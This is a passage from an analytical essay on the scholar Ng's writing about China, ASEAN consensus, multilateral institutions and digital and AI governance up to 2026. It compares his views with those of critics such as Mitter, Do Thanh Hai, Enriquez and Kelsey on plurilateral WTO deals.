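The chair asked whether China was revolutionary or revisionist. Ng answered that it wants a peaceful order with itself in a central place, and that "revisionist" is too simple because China wants to preserve much of the present system. With the United States attacking that system, he thought China's defence of the UN was now critical to maintaining it. He did not expect China to lead a separate order, and gave several reasons:

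- The SCO admitted India and Pakistan, which have since obstructed each other and made it much less effective.
- BRICS has also expanded, and the Iran war has split it. Ng compared this to ASEAN's enlargement of its Regional Forum in the 1990s, which produced an inclusive club that could not agree on anything.
- BRICS has a $100 billion reserve arrangement for financial crises. A comparable Asian scheme has $240 billion, and Ng thought even that too small to matter without the IMF.
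- Northeast Asia has no regional organisation, because China does not get along well enough with its nearest neighbours to create one.

This view of BRICS is more relaxed than his 2024 article suggests. The two views are compatible if the hierarchy is mainly between members and outsiders, and consensus protects the members from one another.

Ng also told the committee that China had been consistent about the UN for almost thirty years. He cited a 1990s statement in which Deng Xiaoping refused to lead the Third World, and a declaration by the group that became the SCO, which Ng dated to three years later. The second quotation is weak evidence because its wording matches Xi Jinping's speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2021.

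He compared the technological rivalry between the United States and China to the Cold War, when great powers fought through proxies. Now they direct security rules and industrial policies at companies, including some with no connection to either country. Companies have responded by separating their operations that deal with China from those that deal with the United States. Ng called for clear, universal trade rules, so that neither power could apply its own rules selectively to everyone else.

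Ng raised digital rules again when members asked where Britain and China might cooperate. China's white paper on global governance calls for new rules in fast-changing fields such as digital technology, and Ng suggested that Britain, with its experience of shaping laws and norms, should work with China on some of these rules despite their "philosophical differences". He did not mention AI, but Mitter said that China uses subsidised prices and fast delivery to get its 5G and emerging AI technologies into developing countries ahead of Western competitors.

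Ng declined to advise on British foreign policy but said that a government keeps fewer options open the more it prioritizes values.

### The case for engaging China

Five days later, Ng (2026) argued in *Engaging China in a Post-Liberal Order* that Western governments should engage with China, drawing on Southeast Asia's experience. He wrote that most governments in the region distrust both great powers, so they hedge between them and deal with China transactionally. They have gained economically, and in his view the region's democracies have neither sacrificed their strategic autonomy nor come under pressure to change their political norms.

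His other argument concerns the rules of multilateral bodies. Newly independent states made sovereign equality a universal norm through the UN after 1945. China says it supports this principle, so other governments can hold it to its word. Making decisions by consensus gives the principle practical force, though Ng admits it also slows them down. Institutions, including ASEAN, develop slowly when interests diverge and no accepted leader drives them, but he expects cooperation to be robust once members agree.

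Others are much more worried about Chinese influence. *Pivotal Powers* (2024), from the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, describes China as an aggressive actor that coordinates with Russia to influence existing institutions while creating new ones. Mitter gave the International Relations and Defence Committee the example of the UN Human Rights Council, where China has tried to redefine human rights in economic terms and move away from individual civil liberties.

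Ng would reply that partners push back when their interests are at stake and that multilateral rules prevent dominance. This argument holds reasonably well for the SCO or for ASEAN's meetings with China. It holds less well for the Human Rights Council, which decides by majority vote, so consensus offers no protection. Ng's own 2021 model also gives some reason for concern, because he used it to predict that diplomatic skill will decide contests in which states have equal standing. He told the committee that China's younger officials are bolder, speak several languages and can press for a larger role at the UN. He saw this as a staffing matter with no sinister purpose, but skilled diplomats can change norms whether or not they have such a purpose.

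China can also avoid multilateral limits. Ng himself said that it gains influence much more effectively through bilateral relations, and Mitter recalled its undeclared boycott of Australian wine and other products after Australia called for an international inquiry into Covid. Ng argued that partners can resist, citing examples including Myanmar's cancellation of the Myitsone dam about fifteen years ago, which cost China a lot of money. The cancellation shows that a small state can refuse a project, but it shows less about how a state can withstand economic punishment.

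Writing in the same issue of ISIS Malaysia's magazine as Ng, Do Thanh Hai of the Diplomatic Academy of Vietnam argues that consensus and non-interference preserve ASEAN's cohesion but limit its ability to act decisively. He describes collisions, ramming and the use of water cannon at disputed reefs in the South China Sea. He says ASEAN can ease tensions and keep talks going there, but cannot enforce international law or offset raw power.

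Ng accepts much of this and asks for realistic expectations. His defence of consensus persuasively explains why ASEAN has survived, but the same rule can also help a large power such as China, which needs only one member on its side to keep ASEAN silent. In July 2012, ASEAN failed to issue a joint communiqué because of a dispute over the South China Sea, while Cambodia, which is close to China, held the chair.

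## Digital and AI governance in his work, 2012–2026

Technology is an occasional subject in Ng's work, including his evidence to the House of Lords. He usually approaches it through questions about institutions, such as whether existing law can deal with a new weapon or who should write the rules for digital trade. AI appears only late and briefly in his work. As of July 2026, RSIS listed no publication or talk by him with AI in its title, though he has co-written a report that discusses it.

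### Social media and drones, 2012–2020

Ng's earliest article on a digital subject, *Kony 2012* (Ng, 2012), was about an online film. The non-profit group Invisible Children released the thirty-minute video about Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, in March 2012, and it drew more than 50 million views in three days. Ng admired it as publicity but feared it would lead to bad policy. The film focused on a single villain and relied on footage from before 2005, when the suffering was at its most dramatic. By 2012 Kony's group numbered several hundred people, including captives, and was one of many militias in an area nearly the size of France. Ng expected the area to remain unstable with or without Kony.

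Ng knew the conflict from working in northern Uganda, and the article is strongest on what the film left out. He did not discuss what governments or social media companies should do about misleading material that spreads this quickly.

He came closer to a question of regulation in January 2020, after the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. In *Proxies and Drones*, Ng (2020) thought most commentators were missing a larger problem by debating whether the killing was legal. He thought governments obey international law out of enlightened self-interest and stop when the law provides no workable way to deal with a threat.

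Drones are such a threat because their owners can strike accurately from a distance and then deny it. Using proxy militias is deniable in much the same way. If a government uses both, its victim struggles to prove who was responsible, and the government can appeal to its sovereignty when the victim wants to retaliate. Ng's example was the attack on Saudi oil refineries in September 2019. Houthi rebels in Yemen claimed responsibility, American intelligence blamed Iran, and Iran denied involvement.

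The victim then has two bad options. It can act without the other state's consent, as the United States did when it killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan, or it can respect that state's sovereignty and live with the danger, as the United States did when bin Laden was in Sudan in the 1990s. Ng called for a new legal regime for these "invisible threats", a term he took from the Harvard law professor Gabriella Blum, but he did not describe one. Such a regime would need a way to establish who had sent a drone, which is as much a technical problem as a legal one. In the article, Ng discussed deniable weapons but not weapons that use AI to choose their own targets.

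### Remote work and strategic resources, 2023

Ng's fullest argument about digital technology concerns jobs. He and Kaewkamol Pitakdumrongkit, then head of CMS, published it in January 2023 as the RSIS commentary *Digitalization, Disruption, and Divisions*.

Ng and Pitakdumrongkit begin with three elements of an economy: capital, production and labour. Finance and supply chains became partly global in the twentieth century, but most workers stayed where they were, and many lost out as a result. Digital work changes this because people can do it from anywhere. During the Covid lockdowns, companies and governments found that they could coordinate many kinds of work from people's homes. Ng and Pitakdumrongkit reason that if a job no longer requires an office, it may not require the worker to live in the same country either, so people could choose where to live separately from where they contribute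 economically.

Governments have built much of their policy on the assumption that the two go together. Ng and Pitakdumrongkit expected problems for tax jurisdictions, regulation, information security, currency controls and migration, and labour shortages in some places. They gave Singapore as an example of a country that could lose workers. Its income taxes are fairly low, but its housing is expensive, so workers who can earn a Singaporean salary elsewhere have a reason to leave.

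They also compared this change with earlier waves of globalisation, when opposition came mostly from people who could not share in the benefits and eventually faded or failed. This time some of the losers would be states, which cannot move. Ng and Pitakdumrongkit concluded that governments needed multilateral rules, since their first reaction to disruption is often to act alone. But they thought effective rules were unlikely, because the great periods of institution-building had followed the Second World War and the Cold War, when national interests were unusually well aligned, and they saw no similar alignment ahead.

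For the near term, they proposed only systematic research into how companies, governments and workers saw the change, and discussions alongside existing summits on smart cities and digitalisation. They also said countries could meanwhile build networks of partnerships that were not divided along the lines of the rivalry between China and the United States.

The logic is sound, but the commentary gives no figures for how many people had begun to work across borders, and it acknowledges that much of the evidence was anecdotal. It also does not say which organisation should write the rules. Tax, migration and data protection belong to different ministries and international bodies, so a single "multilateral agenda" would be hard to assemble. The commentary does not mention AI, although OpenAI had released ChatGPT two months earlier. Its forecast assumes that companies will still need people for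 digital work and will merely look for them further away, which is less safe to assume now than it was then.

In October 2023, Ng wrote about the materials on which digital economies depend. In *The Strategic Risks of Systemic Instability*, Ng (2023) compared export controls to a bank run. A depositor who doubts a bank is sensible to withdraw money early, but if everyone does so, the bank fails. Similarly, a government may be prudent to label certain resources or components "strategic" and restrict their sale, but its restrictions make those goods scarcer and push other governments to do the same.

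The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig had shown that deposit insurance can stop bank runs. Ng accepted that this remedy did not transfer well to strategic goods and instead proposed talks on open, rules-based access to them. He argued that strategic goods have the characteristics of public goods, partly because they are increasingly important in digital economies. This uses the term loosely, because economists call something a public good only when no one can be kept from using it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Export controls work because governments can keep others from getting strategic goods. The stable trading system that Ng wants to protect fits the definition better.

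He did not say which components he had in mind. His next RSIS commentary, *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures Amid Geopolitical Rivalry* (2023), is about how China and the United States might escape a cycle of retaliation, and does not discuss digital technology.

### Small states and AI, 2024

AI governance first becomes a clear theme in Ng's work with *Small States and the Multilateral System* (Lupel, Pitakdumrongkit and Ng, 2024), a policy report for the International Peace Institute, a New York think tank. The report examines how small countries influence international rules. It draws on roundtables organised with Singapore, which convenes the Forum of Small States, an informal group of 108 countries with populations near or under ten million.

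They describe AI as a technology that crosses borders but that governments regulate nationally. The resulting patchwork of standards makes a global system harder to build. Although AI affects everyone, discussion tends to centre on larger, richer countries with a technology industry, and poorer small states are the most likely to have no voice in it.

Lupel and his co-authors recommend that small states with expertise share it. Singapore set up the Digital Forum of Small States in 2022 to do this and, with Rwanda, led work on an AI governance playbook for its members. Lupel and his co-authors also suggest permanent arrangements outside the UN system, including support for think tanks, where pooling knowledge brings large benefits. They see a chance for small states to help build the first global arrangements for digital cooperation.

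The case for small states' influence on AI rests mainly on examples from other fields. Estonia used its knowledge of cybersecurity to hold the first formal Security Council meeting on the subject in 2021, and island states kept climate change on the international agenda for three decades. These are impressive examples of getting a subject discussed, but AI may be harder to influence because a few companies in a few countries develop the most capable systems, and small states cannot outvote a company. Lupel and colleagues say who should help write AI rules, but not what rules they would want. Readers cannot tell which of the three wrote the passages on AI.

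Ng spoke on the subject himself on 10 October 2024, when he chaired a CMS webinar. RSIS had advertised it as a discussion of whether governments should pass their own rules and then try to make them compatible, or agree on an international regime before legislating at home.

His introduction is available only as a paraphrase in the centre's newsletter, *ASEAN Looks to 2025 and Beyond* (2025). Ng noted that governments had to bring domestic policy to bodies such as the UN and ASEAN, and debate it at home to reconcile it with regional agreements. He asked the speakers how countries could put the small states' playbook and similar regional initiatives into practice given their domestic difficulties. He asked this as chair and did not say whether the domestic or the international level should come first.

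The speakers had firmer proposals. According to RSIS's *AI Governance* (2024), Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wanted international standards for civilian AI, with specialised organisations to give states a reason to adopt them, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for aviation. He also wanted a reporting mechanism to help enforce the standards. Aaron Maniam of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government argued that each organisation's structure shapes the rules it produces, so the UN, which seeks common ground, produces a framework about inclusion and the public good. This argument is close to Ng's interest in how institutions affect norms, but it was Maniam who applied it to AI.

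### Enriquez's commentaries on AI

The centre's two commentaries devoted to AI are by Ng's colleague Jose Miguelito Enriquez. RSIS states on its commentaries that the views are the authors' own, so these two are not evidence of what Ng thinks.

In January 2024, Enriquez reviewed Singapore's newly proposed framework for generative AI in *Singapore's Proposal on Global Generative AI Governance*. He called it a useful blueprint for international discussion, with concrete ideas such as shared responsibility between AI model developers and the companies that build applications on their models. He found it weaker on copyright, where it offered no specific solution. He also wanted developers to report their energy use and carbon emissions, and warned that labels identifying AI-generated images would work only if everyone agreed on one tamper-proof standard. Because the European Union's negotiations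 over its AI Act had been long and heated, he advised Singapore to begin informally with like-minded governments, companies and civil society groups.

His March 2025 commentary, also from RSIS, is about the AI Action Summit in Paris that February. About sixty countries signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. Enriquez found some hope in the number of signatures and looked to middle powers and small states to keep up the momentum. He also asked how effective global oversight could be without the United States or China, where many of the major developers are based. He proposed using international frameworks for broad goals such as safety, and domestic policy for matters such as whether a language model suits the local culture.

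Enriquez's optimism about the declaration needs some qualification, since signing a statement of priorities requires little of a government. Only four of ASEAN's ten members at the time signed it: Cambodia, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand.

### The e-commerce agreement of 2026

Ng returned to digital rules in May 2026 with Mary Elizabeth Chelliah, an adjunct senior fellow at RSIS and former principal trade specialist at Singapore's trade ministry. *Re-Examining Plurilateral Approaches Following the WTO's Recent Ministerial Conference in Cameroon* (Chelliah and Ng, 2026) discusses what governments should do when WTO members cannot agree. Trade ministers had met in Yaoundé that March and made no progress on old disputes over issues such as agriculture.

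In Yaoundé, ministers also failed to renew a temporary moratorium, so it lapsed. Under it, WTO members had agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as software downloaded from abroad. Chelliah and Ng date the moratorium to 1997, but ministers adopted it in May 1998. Members are now free to charge these duties.

A separate text on e-commerce also failed to win the support of every member, and sixty-six of them decided to go ahead with it among themselves. This plurilateral agreement, meaning one among some members of a larger body, is technically outside the WTO. Chelliah and Ng expect common rules to help small companies most, since these companies cannot afford legal advice for every country where they sell.

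Chelliah and Ng justify the approach with a distinction that Singapore's president, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, drew at Davos in January 2026 between "Plan A", an agreement among all WTO members, and "Plan B", a plurilateral agreement that lets willing governments go ahead while the rest continue to argue. Singapore has followed a similar course since 1999, when it responded to a failed WTO conference in Seattle by seeking free trade agreements. Chelliah and Ng write that governments which obstruct a deal will not stop it and will "merely miss out" on its advantages.

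They recognise the danger that Plan B could become normal practice and leave fewer forums open to everyone. But they argue that the WTO still matters even when it produces no agreement, because it brought the governments together and gave them a deadline, and nearly three-quarters of world trade still takes place under its rules.

Chelliah and Ng think digital regulation tends in practice to produce "most favoured nation" treatment, trade lawyers' term for treating all trading partners equally. A government can easily limit a tariff cut to its treaty partners, because customs officers know where goods come from. But once it writes a rule into domestic law, it generally applies that rule to everyone. A law that recognises electronic signatures, for instance, would be awkward to restrict to contracts with sixty-five other countries. Companies from outside the agreement therefore get much the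 same treatment as those inside it.

They contrast the e-commerce agreement with the United States' recent bilateral deals, called Agreements on Reciprocal Trade. They regard these deals as contracts without general rules or institutions, unlike ordinary free trade agreements, which provide a way to settle disputes.

### Kelsey's case against plurilateral deals

Jane Kelsey, an emeritus professor of law at the University of Auckland, had set out the opposing case shortly before the conference in a briefing for the Third World Network, an advocacy organisation based in Malaysia. *Remaking the multilateral rules-based trade system* (Kelsey, 2026) argues that plurilateral deals will leave smaller and poorer countries to follow rules set by others.

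Her central point is that when the WTO negotiates many subjects together and needs everyone's consent, a developing country can withhold agreement on digital trade until it gets something on agriculture. It loses that leverage if the richer members can settle digital trade separately. Kelsey cites an Australian parliamentary committee that reached much the same conclusion in 2023, although Australia convened the e-commerce negotiations with Japan and Singapore. The committee added that many developing countries had chosen to take part in such talks.

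Kelsey also objects to the way governments adopted the agreement. The WTO's founding treaty requires consensus before a plurilateral agreement can join its rulebook. In a statement after the conference, published by Scoop as *What WTO's Failure To Adopt The Investment Facilitation Agreement Really Means*, she complained that 66 of the 166 members had gone outside the organisation while still calling the result a WTO agreement. She had warned in the briefing that such an agreement could not use the WTO's system for settling disputes. This complicates Chelliah and Ng's argument, which cites dispute settlement as an advantage of proper trade agreements over the American deals.

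According to Kelsey, the e-commerce text commits its parties to making the moratorium on customs duties permanent and applying it to all WTO members. So although the moratorium has lapsed for the WTO as a whole, it would continue among the governments that adopted the text. She reports that several developing countries left the negotiations because of this provision.

Chelliah and Ng's argument about outsiders addresses only part of Kelsey's complaint. They suggest that companies from countries outside the agreement will not face discrimination. But if the same rules apply to those companies, their governments have to accept regulations they had no part in writing, which is what Kelsey means by rule-takers. Ng had worried in 2024 that unequal formats were eroding the equality of states, and he does not explain why this one is different. The agreement could be defended on the grounds that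 any government willing to accept its terms can join. That makes it less exclusive than BRICS, but governments that join later still have to accept rules written by others.

Kelsey's position has weaknesses too. Consensus protects a poor country from rules it dislikes, but it also lets one member block an agreement that most poor countries want. By her own count, 91 of the 128 governments behind a separate plurilateral agreement on investment were developing countries. India had blocked that agreement's adoption before the conference, and the agreement failed again in Yaoundé. She attributes the support partly to pressure, especially from China, but that probably does not explain all of it. The e-commerce text is also milder than the one its sponsors first wanted, because the Biden administration withdrew American proposals on data flows and software.

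Her evidence on the United States is harder to dismiss. Washington has used its bilateral tariff deals to make partners support a permanent moratorium, including Indonesia, previously a strong critic of the moratorium. Chelliah and Ng treat the bilateral deals and the plurilateral agreement as distinct models, but in practice a government can use the deals to recruit support for the agreement's policies.

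### Digital rules in Southeast Asia in late 2026

ASEAN has so far relied on voluntary guidance for AI. It published its Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024 and an expanded version covering generative AI in early 2025. Vietnam has gone further with its own AI law, in force since March 2026, so companies in the region face a shared set of recommendations alongside differing national requirements. For digital trade, ASEAN has been working on a Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), with common rules on matters such as data flows, digital identities and electronic payments across borders. In May 2026, Chelliah and Ng described DEFA as still under negotiation. They want governments that belong to several digital agreements to keep those agreements consistent with one another and with global rules. Chatham House's *The Philippines did not deliver a South China Sea Code of Conduct*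 (2026) credits ASEAN's November summit in Manila with important progress on regional connectivity, but it is unclear whether the leaders signed DEFA there.

Singapore will chair ASEAN in 2027. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has chosen the theme "Deeper Integration, Wider Partnerships", according to The Straits Times' *What ASEAN can and cannot do for Singapore* (2026). Wong also urged ASEAN and the UN to work towards a more inclusive and trusted digital future, according to AsiaOne's *For ASEAN, answer is to strengthen multilateralism and reinforce work of UN* (2026). The chair can put digital rules high on the agenda but cannot impose them. DEFA could in principle use the "ASEAN minus X" formula because it is an economic agreement, but regional AI rules that dealt with security or human rights could not.
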